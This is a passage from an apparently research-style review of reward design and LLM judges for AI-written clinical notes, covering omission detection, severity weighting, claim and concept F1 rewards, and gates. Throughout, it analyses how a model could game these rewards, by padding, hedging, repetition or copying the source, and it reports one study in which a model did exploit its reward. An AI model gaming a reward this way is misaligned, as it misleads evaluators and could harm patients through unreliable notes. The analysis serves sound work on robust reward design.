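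Fox and colleagues treat paired discrimination as an upper limit, because a hospital checking a single note has no error-free version to compare it with. In training, however, GRPO and DPO both compare several summaries of the same source, so the paired results are the more relevant ones for a reward. For the best version, the flawed note scored lower in 43% of omission pairs, the two notes tied in 41%, and the flawed note must have scored higher in the remaining 16%. If a training group contained such a pair, the reward would favour the complete note less than half the time. Real groups are also harder to judge because their summaries differ in many ways at once.

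People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, whether the errors were omissions or wrong statements. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

### Why rewording the prompt didn't help

Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, both those with omissions and clean ones. The two yes-or-no versions that checked completeness flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

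The team also tried three wordings of the prompt for a judge that their company, Composo, uses in its product. The original prompt includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line changed paired discrimination from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised paired discrimination to 0.556 and the share of omissions detected from 13.1% to 25.6%, with no increase in false alarms. This was the most successful change of wording, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

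An automatic prompt optimiser did no better. It rewrites a prompt using feedback on the prompt's errors and keeps changes that improve the results. One optimised prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original prompt on 47 new ones.

Fox and colleagues attribute these failures to the judge having nothing to examine. The judge can compare an invented examination with the transcript, but a missing allergy isn't in the note, so the judge has to identify the allergy before it can detect the omission. Asking "is anything important missing?" leaves that search to the judge, however the prompt words it.

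### Listing facts and checking each one

A better approach is to list the facts first and then look for each one in the note. The team's own pipeline does this in four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A checker decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
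4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other successful method was a prompt that the optimiser had written in an earlier search. It has the judge list the transcript's facts and check them one by one in a single call. It performed poorly at first because the judge couldn't reason before answering. With a reasoning budget, the judge gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so the team could flag any note that scored lower.

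The table compares these methods with the best of the eight judges and with a simpler checklist of about 62 extracted but ungraded facts.

| Method | Paired, omissions | Paired, added or altered | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple fact checklist | 0.82 | 0.67 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline with severity grades | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
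| Optimised prompt with reasoning | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods detected 39.7% and 58.9% of the critical omissions. In the 57 notes where the omitted fact was restated elsewhere, the pipeline flagged none and the optimised prompt flagged four.

A further experiment separated the effect of the list from the effect of checking each item. On held-out pairs, an ordinary judge reached 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the pipeline's list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63. Separate verdicts on a similar list reached 0.79, so most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts. Without a list, letting the ordinary judge reason for longer raised its result to 0.67.

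The pipeline has an advantage in this test because the team built the test in much the same way, by using the same model to list facts from the transcript. The simple checklist's results partly address this objection, because it did as well on omissions with facts that came from a different model and separate prompts. A physician also sided with the pipeline in all ten of the disagreements he reviewed without knowing which method had given which verdict. However, he is one of the authors, and a company that sells evaluation tools designed the pipeline.

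Performance also changed on 261 real notes from the commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified failure, while the optimised prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes are incomplete in many places, so a method that flags anything missing will flag far more of them. With a new threshold, the optimised prompt detected 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

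### A good alarm can be a poor reward

The study tests judges on finished notes but does not use them to train a note writer. The results still suggest that the best method for warning a doctor may not be the best for training one of these writers.

Averaging the verdicts works badly as a warning because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the average. The pipeline found an average of 95.3% of the listed facts in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. A threshold on that average detected 7.6% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts to flag any note with an absent critical fact detected 20.6%.

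In training, a small difference in the average can be enough, because GRPO scales the differences within each group. The simple checklist flags almost every clean note, so it is useless for flagging individual notes, but it ranked the two notes in a pair more accurately than any other method in the table. The pipeline's rule gives only a pass or a fail, so every output in a group could get the same score, which would give no training signal.

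A reward based on the checklist would need a separate test for false statements, because adding an invented statement doesn't reduce the share of facts found. The checklist scored 0.67 on added or altered content, well below the best ordinary judge's 0.94. The optimised prompt did well on such content, but it gives nearly all clean notes a 10, so as a reward it would produce mostly ties among good summaries.

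### Weighting facts by severity

An average can also give important facts more weight. In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do this for the part of a clinical note that records the patient's history. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation, identifies the ones missing from the note, and suggests up to ten possible diagnoses. It then grades each fact by its importance to those diagnoses. The penalty for an omission is 1 point if the fact is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

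In their example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure reports fatigue and dizziness. The generated note omits five facts:

| Omitted fact | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her haemoglobin is low | 1 |
| Her heart function is slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She travelled to Vermont | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers on the trip | 0.1 |
| She has no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat | 0.1 |

The low haemoglobin, which could explain the fatigue, accounts for 1 of the 1.8 points, or 56%. In a simple count it would be one omission in five. The last grade is questionable because breathlessness when lying flat is a classic sign of worsening heart failure, so many doctors would want the note to say that she doesn't have it.

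A second score, uniqueness, measures how hard a fact is to replace. If pain and swelling both point to inflammation, each scores 1/2, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation from either one. A fact that is the only evidence for or against a diagnosis scores 1. The penalty for an omission is the higher of its importance and uniqueness scores, and the total is the sum over all omissions. This rule heavily penalizes leaving out the only clue to a rare disease, but it can also give trivial facts too much weight. If Lyme disease were among the ten possible diagnoses and the Vermont trip were the only fact supporting it, the penalty for leaving out the trip would rise from 0.1 to 1, however unlikely the disease was.

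Weighting the omissions made little difference when Schumacher and colleagues compared eight language models. GPT-4's notes omitted an average of 3.7 facts, with a total penalty of 2.4, and Llama 2's omitted 9.8, with a penalty of 6.5. The average penalty per omission was between 0.62 and 0.66 for every model, so the models rank in the same order by penalty as by number of omissions. The weights matter more in training, which compares notes on the same patient that omit different facts.

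As a reward, weighted recall would divide the weight of the facts included by the total weight of the facts wanted. Suppose that 2 of the 30 facts in the earlier example are critical, 8 are important and 20 are neither, and that their weights add up to 8. If the nodule is critical, it makes up one eighth of the score instead of one thirtieth. Including it adds 0.10 to expected recall, while including the patient's occupation adds 0.012, so the model now gets a higher expected reward for including the nodule.

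With these weights, ten minor facts are still worth as much as one critical fact. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a missing safety-critical item should cap the whole score, so that no number of other items can make up for it. It cites a study in which models covered administrative items well but often omitted emergency escalation or warnings about unsafe treatments. In training, though, a cap may leave all the summaries in a group tied if they all omit the critical fact, and a single fact wrongly graded as critical could decide the score.

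### Agreement on what is critical

Severity weights are only as reliable as the importance grades they are based on. In tests by Fox and colleagues, two leading models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.177 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models using a written rubric reached 0.662. The two results involve different pairs of models and different sets of facts, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement.

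Consistent grades can still be too severe. Both models graded more facts as critical with the rubric than without it. The team's physician reviewed ten facts that had caused the pipeline to flag a note. He at first agreed that only one was critical, then agreed on six after looking at more of the context. He considered all ten clinically important, so the disagreement was about how severe they were. An outside clinician who applied the rubric to 12 findings gave 9 of them the same grade and differed by one grade on the other 3.

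In *MED-OMIT*, three doctors agreed with GPT-4's importance grade for 89.3% of facts, but the test made agreement easy because the form already showed the grade and the doctors only had to change it if they disagreed. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether the note omitted the fact, which the form left blank.

Clinicians also disagree with each other about omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that finds possible omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of its suggestions and agreed on 72% of them (kappa 0.43), both accepting 71 and both rejecting 109. They rejected suggestions more often because the fact wasn't important enough than because the summary already contained it.

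### Evidence from other teams

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about judges in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, without planting any errors. They asked three language models whether medical chatbots' answers to patients were complete, and compared the results with clinicians' ratings. The judges' AUROC for telling complete answers from incomplete ones was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Adding examples to the prompt or using a more detailed rubric changed how many answers the judges marked as incomplete, but didn't make them better at telling the two apart.

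Even when the judges and clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. A reward based on such a judge could teach the model to add something other than what the clinicians found missing. These results come from answers to patients rather than summaries, and completeness is harder to define without a source document.

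Bedi and colleagues provide evidence for checking items one at a time. In their CARE system, GPT-5-mini rates each sentence of the source twice, once for importance and once for whether the summary covers it. CARE then shows a reviewer the sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. With thresholds set to miss at most 15% of omissions in an average document, it found about 90% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified. They didn't test a judge that asks one general question, so the study doesn't show how much the separate ratings helped.

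The system found so many omissions partly because it showed the reviewer a lot of the source text, 29% of sentences for consultations and 62% for hospital stays. It may still help doctors. In a small trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions alone and 79.0% together with the system, and the reviews took no longer. The system's weights don't depend on severity. Bedi and colleagues leave severity weighting for future work.

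### When leaving a fact out is good summarising

For hospital stays, GPT-5 marked 48.6% of the source sentences in that study as important and missing from the summary. An average stay had about 56 such sentences, while the average summary had about 17 sentences in total. Some of the 56 would repeat one another, and one summary sentence can cover several source sentences. But a reward that required all 56 would push the model towards reproducing the record.

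Fox and colleagues' pipeline had a similar problem. When they made it flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it detected 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. The team attributes these false positives to good notes routinely leaving out supporting facts.

Including too much is also an error. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, the product with fewer omissions (33 versus 55) had more irrelevant or misplaced text (15 instances versus 4). With only two products and 22 notes from each, this could be a coincidence, but it is the trade-off one would expect. A doctor who has to search through irrelevant details may overlook a critical finding even though the summary contains it.

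A fact's relevance depends on the purpose of the summary. *MED-OMIT* grades facts by their effect on the diagnosis, which makes sense for a history taken at the start of a visit. A discharge summary also has to include what the next doctor needs to do. In the earlier heart failure example, the lung nodule may not affect the diagnosis and so may get the lowest grade, 0.1, but the family doctor needs to know about it to arrange the next scan.

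## Clinical note generators trained on source claims, reference concepts or both

If a reward measures both accuracy and coverage, a model should gain less by omitting findings. Three recent systems use such rewards for notes written from consultations. Oracle Health's system checks notes against claims extracted from the conversation, one from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) compares medical concepts with those in a reference note, and the Thai system ASCRIBE adds up five scores. All three write SOAP notes, a standard format with sections for the patient's account (subjective), examination and test results (objective), the doctor's assessment, and the plan.

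### Claims extracted from the conversation

Oracle Health's reward adapts a metric from *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The original metric relies mostly on a reference, the clinician's note. GPT-4 splits this note and the generated note into claims, then uses entailment to measure the generated note's precision and recall against the reference. The conversation is used only for a separate score, which checks whether the lines that the model cites support each statement.

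Medical experts agreed with claim recall far more than with older scores. Three experts read pairs of generated notes that two metrics had ranked in opposite orders, and estimated how much of the clinician's note each one covered. For the assessment and plan, their estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with claim recall and −0.39 with ROUGE-L recall. In a separate comparison, the correlations were 0.82 with claim recall and 0.13 with a score based on overlapping medical concepts. These pairs exaggerate the gap, because the metrics ranked most pairs of notes in the same order. The experts also worked from the clinician's note and its list of claims, so their estimates confirm that GPT-4 can detect whether a note contains a claim, but they don't test whether the claims belonged in the note or how well the precision score works.

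*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes its reference claims from the conversation instead of the clinician's note. GPT-4o extracts a list of claims from each conversation once, before training, and the program stores the list. During training, the open model Llama-3.1-8B writes three notes per conversation, and GPT-4o splits each note into claims. The reward is ten times the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the note's claims that pass the check) and recall (the share of the listed claims that the note entails). The GRPO objective printed in the paper omits the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty used in *DeepSeekMath*.

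The paper's formula for precision checks each of the note's claims against the conversation, but its training algorithm compares them with the stored list. Under the formula, a generator could game the reward by copying the whole conversation, as it could with source F1. Under the algorithm, a true detail that GPT-4o had left off its list would count as an error, so the list would work like a gold summary written by a model.

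### Gains on the reward's own metric

Jhaveri and colleagues trained on 800 conversations from a public dialogue-to-SOAP collection and tested on 200 others and on ACI-Bench. They also tried a gate that sets the reward to zero if F1 is below 0.6.

| Test set | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue-to-SOAP | None | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Dialogue-to-SOAP | GRPO, three passes through the data | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
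| Dialogue-to-SOAP | GRPO with gate, two passes | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| ACI-Bench | None | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench | GRPO, three passes | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
| ACI-Bench | GRPO with gate, two passes | 0.896 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

Both kinds of error the metric counts became less common. On the dialogue-to-SOAP test set, the share of claims that failed the check fell from 15.6% to 10.1%, and the share of listed claims missing from the notes fell from 35.4% to 30.8%. On ACI-Bench, the share of failed claims fell less, from 11.4% to 9.2%. The precision score doesn't separate contradictions from unsupported additions, and the listed claims aren't graded by severity, so contradictions or critical omissions could have increased even though the averages improved.

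DocLens is both the reward and the main test, so the table shows that the model learned to satisfy DocLens. Jhaveri and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the ACI-Bench notes from before and after training. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity, and found fewer omissions and unsupported statements in them. On factuality, it preferred the trained model according to the abstract, but preferred the two almost equally according to the results section. The comparison wasn't blind, since the printed prompt labels the notes "Base" and "GRPO". The prompt also puts the base note first. The study includes no ratings by clinicians.

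The preference for brevity is some evidence that the model hadn't started transcribing conversations, although the paper gives no note lengths. The model could still game the reward in other ways. Every claim counts equally, so a model can offset a missing allergy by including any other listed fact. Hedged claims would pass a strict entailment check. The model's instructions also tell it to maximise an F1 score that measures its coverage of required facts. The untrained model had the same instructions, so they can't explain the gain, but the paper doesn't report how the trained model behaves with an ordinary clinical prompt.

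### Matching concepts in a reference note

*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes TalTech's entry in a contest to write SOAP notes from audio without a transcript. The contest ranked entries by concept F1, which TalTech also used as the reward. To calculate it, a program finds the medical terms in the generated note and the reference note, using a keyword list and a medical entity recogniser, and computes the F1 between the two sets.

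The dataset contains 7,200 synthetic conversations for training and 400 for validation. For the test, a system based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote the reference notes from the transcripts, so a high score means that a note mentions the same things as another model's note.

Olev and Alumäe first trained two speech models, Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small, to imitate reference notes, then applied a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with eight notes per conversation. On the validation set, this second stage raised Mini's concept F1 from 0.496 to 0.547 on audio and Small's from 0.537 to 0.576 on transcripts. Scores for shared two-word sequences also rose, from 0.340 to 0.364 for Mini and from 0.382 to 0.409 for Small, although the reward didn't include them.

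Both models won their tracks in the final test. The organisers also had another language model, Gemma 4, check each note's claims against the transcript. The table gives the results on 600 synthetic conversations for the top three teams in each track.

| Team | Concept F1 | Unsupported claims | Contradicted claims | Coverage, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models: TalTech | 0.543 | 0.25% | 0.27% | 4.49 |
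| Small models: NTT-HI-CS | 0.540 | 0.24% | 0.55% | 4.37 |
| Small models: KUSLP | 0.515 | 0.38% | 0.37% | 4.46 |
| Larger models: TalTech | 0.563 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 4.50 |
| Larger models: KUSLP | 0.544 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 4.32 |
| Larger models: NTT-HI-CS | 0.539 | 0.41% | 0.30% | 4.38 |

This is better outside evidence than Jhaveri and colleagues have, because a different organisation ran the check and used the transcript, which the reward ignores. TalTech's larger model had the lowest rate of unsupported claims of any entry, though not the lowest rate of contradictions. But the check compared teams with different models and training methods, and did not include TalTech's models before reinforcement learning. Olev and Alumäe conclude that the reward improved concept F1 without increasing hallucinations or note length. Their results show only that hallucinations were low and note length was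 normal after training. They report no ratings by clinicians.

They worried that the model would list plausible concepts to raise its recall. There is little sign of this. The notes averaged about 296 words, close to the other leading entries, and the larger model's concept precision (0.59) was higher than its recall (0.54). They credit the precision part of F1, which limits guessing concepts but doesn't remove the incentive. At an F1 of 0.563, adding any concept with more than a 28% chance of a match still raises the expected score.

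Across the 21 entries that the organisers judged, concept F1 had a rank correlation of 0.91 with Gemma's faithfulness rating. Olev and Alumäe acknowledge that the two measures may agree less on single notes, which matters because training depends on comparing several notes on the same conversation.

### Errors that leave the concepts unchanged

A set of concepts contains no information about how they relate to each other or to the patient. In each row below, the two notes mention the same concepts, so the generated note could get a perfect concept F1.

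| Reference note | Generated note | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reports chest pain. Denies fever. | Reports fever. Denies chest pain. | Negation |
| Patient has asthma. Mother had breast cancer. | Patient had breast cancer. Mother has asthma. | Who has the condition |
| Stopped warfarin, then started apixaban. | Stopped apixaban, then started warfarin. | Timing |

In this respect the score is cruder than the fact labels of the 2019 radiology reward, which at least distinguish present from absent. The reward neither encourages nor discourages these errors. TalTech's models had already learned from thousands of reference notes, and Gemma labelled fewer than 3 in 1,000 of their claims as contradicted by the transcript. This low rate comes from the earlier training, and it could rise if reinforcement learning ran for longer or the recordings were harder to follow.

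*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* is less favourable to concept matching. Its reward for answers to clinical questions combines a language-model judge with concept F1. Tanna and Jindal found that the model learned early in training to exploit this reward through padding and repetition. They added a third term, weighted 0.1, that penalises repeated word sequences.

They don't explain which part of the reward encouraged padding, but one possible reason is the F1 formula. An answer with no correct concepts has an F1 of zero, so adding any concept that might be right raises its expected score. Repeating a concept has no effect because each one counts once. Early answers were sometimes so incoherent that the program found no concepts in them, and the concept score then gave the model nothing to learn from. TalTech probably avoided this stage by training on reference notes first.

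Concept overlap also did poorly on its own. With the small model Phi-3-mini, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference was 56.0% before training and 68.0% after supervised training. Reinforcement learning reached 59.2% with the concept score, 66.7% with the judge and 70.0% with both. The test had only 500 questions, and neither the combined reward's lead over supervised training (p = 0.41) nor its lead over the judge alone (p = 0.18) was statistically significant. All three reinforcement-learning runs included the repetition penalty, so the study doesn't measure how much padding the penalty prevented.

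Both systems also depend on software to recognise the concepts. On a labelled clinical sample, the tool that Tanna and Jindal used found 67% of the concepts, and 78% of those it reported were correct. If the tool misses a drug in the reference, the generator receives no penalty for leaving that drug out.

### Five rewards for Thai notes

TalTech also tried having its smaller model write a table of facts before the note, but rewarded only the note. This version had more unsupported claims than the main one (0.39% compared with 0.25%), though it was also trained on transcripts instead of audio. *ASCRIBE*, from the company Looloo Health, uses a similar list but rewards its contents too. A small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, first lists the facts in the transcript, each with a short quotation and one of six levels of clinical significance, ranging from facts that affect the diagnosis to irrelevant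 ones. It then writes the note.

The reference for each consultation is another list of facts and levels, which Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts from the transcript. Four of the rewards are

facts = the F1 of the model's listed facts against the reference facts

significance = listed facts that match a reference fact and have the same level / all listed facts

completeness = reference facts that the note entails / all reference facts

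grounding = statements in the note that the transcript supports / all statements in the note

The fifth checks the format. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total is

3 × format + 2 × facts + significance + 4 × completeness + 3 × grounding

The facts and significance rewards apply only to the list, so a model could grade an allergy correctly, earn the significance reward and still leave the allergy out of the note. The completeness reward also does not weight facts by significance level, unlike the severity-weighted recall described earlier, so an irrelevant fact counts as much as one that affects the diagnosis.

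A printed example about a patient with a sore throat shows the effect. Its 28 reference facts include that the patient had no further questions and said that "ah" felt like a hiccup. A trained model's note gained credit for mentioning the hiccup remark and lost the same amount for omitting that the cough was dry.

### More complete notes, but similar grounding

The table gives percentages for grounding, overall completeness, and completeness on the three most significant levels. The clinic test set has 50 consultations and ThaiClinicBench has 44. Except where noted, the model is Gemma-4-E4B, instructed to list facts first.

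| Training | Clinic test set | ThaiClinicBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 / 44.2 / 53.4 | 87.0 / 46.6 / 52.9 |
| Completeness and grounding rewards | 84.8 / 61.8 / 71.0 | 88.3 / 63.5 / 71.8 |
| All five rewards | 87.1 / 62.1 / 71.2 | 89.4 / 64.0 / 72.1 |
| All five rewards, synthetic conversations | 86.0 / 64.9 / 75.7 | 89.6 / 69.7 / 77.9 |
| ROUGE-L reward, ordinary prompt | 86.8 / 33.9 / 40.2 | 87.9 / 35.7 / 40.3 |
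| GPT-5.4, no training | 95.2 / 59.6 / 71.2 | 98.3 / 62.6 / 74.6 |

Omissions fell sharply, including omissions of significant facts, but unsupported statements didn't fall consistently. With all five rewards, grounding rose from 87.0 to 87.1 on the clinic test set and from 87.0 to 89.4 on ThaiClinicBench. If the notes grew longer, which the paper doesn't report, the number of unsupported statements per note may have increased. About one statement in ten was still unsupported on ThaiClinicBench, compared with one in sixty for GPT-5.4.

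Adding the facts, significance and format rewards to the other two made little difference. Grounding rose by 2.3 points on one test set and 1.1 on the other, and completeness rose by at most half a point. These gains may not be real, since there were so few test consultations and no margins of error. The ablation adds all three rewards at once, so it can't show which of them helped.

Training with the ROUGE-L reward lowered completeness on the clinic test set to 33.9, from 38.4 for the untrained model with the same ordinary prompt. The reward had the opposite effect in the 2019 radiology experiment. A consultation note has far more to include than a radiology impression of a few lines, so overlap in wording may be a worse guide to its coverage.

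Grok-4.3 judged the notes during training, and two GPT models judged them in the tests using the same instructions. Using different models reduces the risk that the gains came from one judge's quirks, but it wouldn't expose a flaw in the instructions.

A Thai physician checked the GPT judges on notes from 23 other consultations. The judges' verdicts matched the physician's on 88.3% of 571 completeness checks (kappa 0.76) and 88.8% of 240 grounding checks (kappa 0.70). The errors were mostly too strict, since the physician also accepted about 97% of the statements that the grounding judge accepted. No clinician rated the trained models' notes, which the paper names as a limitation.

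Good agreement on single statements may not carry over to whole notes. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind HiMed-RL, trained a model to check notes step by step. It distinguished gold-standard notes from ones containing errors with 98.8% accuracy, but selected the notes physicians preferred with only 56.2% accuracy.

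The Thai results also depend on clean transcripts. When the Looloo Health team used transcripts from automatic speech recognition, which got about 29% of the words wrong, grounding on ThaiClinicBench fell to 72.7 for a model trained with all five rewards. That was still better than the 65.1 to 69.9 for models trained with only two of them.

### Contradictions and repetition in the trained notes

One of the published notes contradicts itself. The patient had dizziness and a one-sided headache after working with chemicals, and told the doctor that their limb strength was normal. The trained model's note records abnormal limb strength in the history and normal limb strength in the examination. The completeness check gave full credit for normal strength because it appears in one of the two sentences.

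The grounding reward should penalise the false sentence, but only slightly. If the transcript supports the note's other six statements, the error lowers grounding from 1 to 0.86 and the total reward by 0.43, out of a maximum of 13. Leaving out any one of the 11 reference facts lowers the total by 0.36. The penalty for falsely reporting limb weakness, which could suggest a stroke in this patient, is therefore barely larger than the penalty for failing to mention that the patient works in a factory.

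Repeating supported statements would also raise the grounding score, as adding empty sentences does. The sore-throat note from the model trained on real consultations mentions the likely viral cause three times and the absence of pus twice. The untrained model may have repeated itself too, so this doesn't prove that the trained model learned to exploit the score. Still, none of the formulas discourages repetition.

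The version trained on synthetic conversations copied a garbled phrase from the transcript and recorded that the patient received "this 'stop medicine'" (in the paper's English translation). A check against the source is unlikely to reject a phrase that appears there, even if no reader could tell which drug it means.

### Weights, minimum thresholds and gates

Developers can combine accuracy and coverage in several ways, and the choice can change which note scores highest. Suppose a model writes three notes on the same consultation. The table shows their scores under ASCRIBE's weights for grounding (3) and completeness (4), under F1, and under a rule that rewards recall only if precision is at least 0.9.

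| Note | Precision | Recall | Weighted sum | F1 | Recall with a minimum precision of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cautious | 0.95 | 0.50 | 4.85 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| B: balanced | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C: includes everything | 0.60 | 1.00 | 5.80 | 0.75 | 0 |

A weighted sum trades completeness against grounding at a fixed rate. With these weights, a gain of 3 points in completeness offsets a loss of 4 in grounding, however poor the grounding already is, so note C scores highest even though 40% of its claims are unsupported. F1 penalises imbalance and ranks B first, but it still lets a gain in one measure offset some loss in the other. With a minimum threshold on precision, no gain in completeness can make up for precision below the limit, so only A receives any reward.

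The weights also may not show which check has the most influence. Because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, ASCRIBE's format reward contributes nothing once all the notes have the right format, despite its weight of 3. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.10 for completeness and 0.03 for grounding, the weighted standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.09. Completeness then has more than four times as much influence as grounding, although its weight is only a third larger. This may be one reason ASCRIBE's training improved completeness much more than grounding.

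A gate withholds the whole reward when a condition fails. The rule in the last column gates on precision alone, but Jhaveri and colleagues gate on F1, which combines precision and recall. All three notes in the table would pass their F1 threshold of 0.6. A note with perfect recall and a precision of 0.43 would also pass, even though more than half of its claims are unsupported. Their gate therefore filters out notes that are poor overall but does not ensure high precision.

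The gate also changes how training treats notes near the limit. If three notes have F1 scores of 0.58, 0.62 and 0.75, their ordinary rewards are 5.8, 6.2 and 7.5, which differ from the average by −0.7, −0.3 and +1.0. With the gate, the first reward drops to 0 and the differences become −4.6, +1.6 and +2.9. Training now reinforces the middle note, although it is only slightly better than the one that failed. Larger differences mean larger updates, which may be why the gated model needed only two passes through the data instead of three. Its final F1 was slightly lower on both test sets.

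If a threshold is so strict that every note in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that consultation. This would often happen with a minimum grounding of 0.9 and a model that averages 0.87. A developer could start with a lower minimum and raise it during training, but none of the three systems tried a separate minimum for accuracy or for coverage.

A percentage threshold can also pass a note with a serious error, because a note with one false statement out of 20 is still 95% grounded. Blocking the note with the false claim of limb weakness would require a rule that rejects any note containing a critical contradiction, and a checker that could reliably recognise one.
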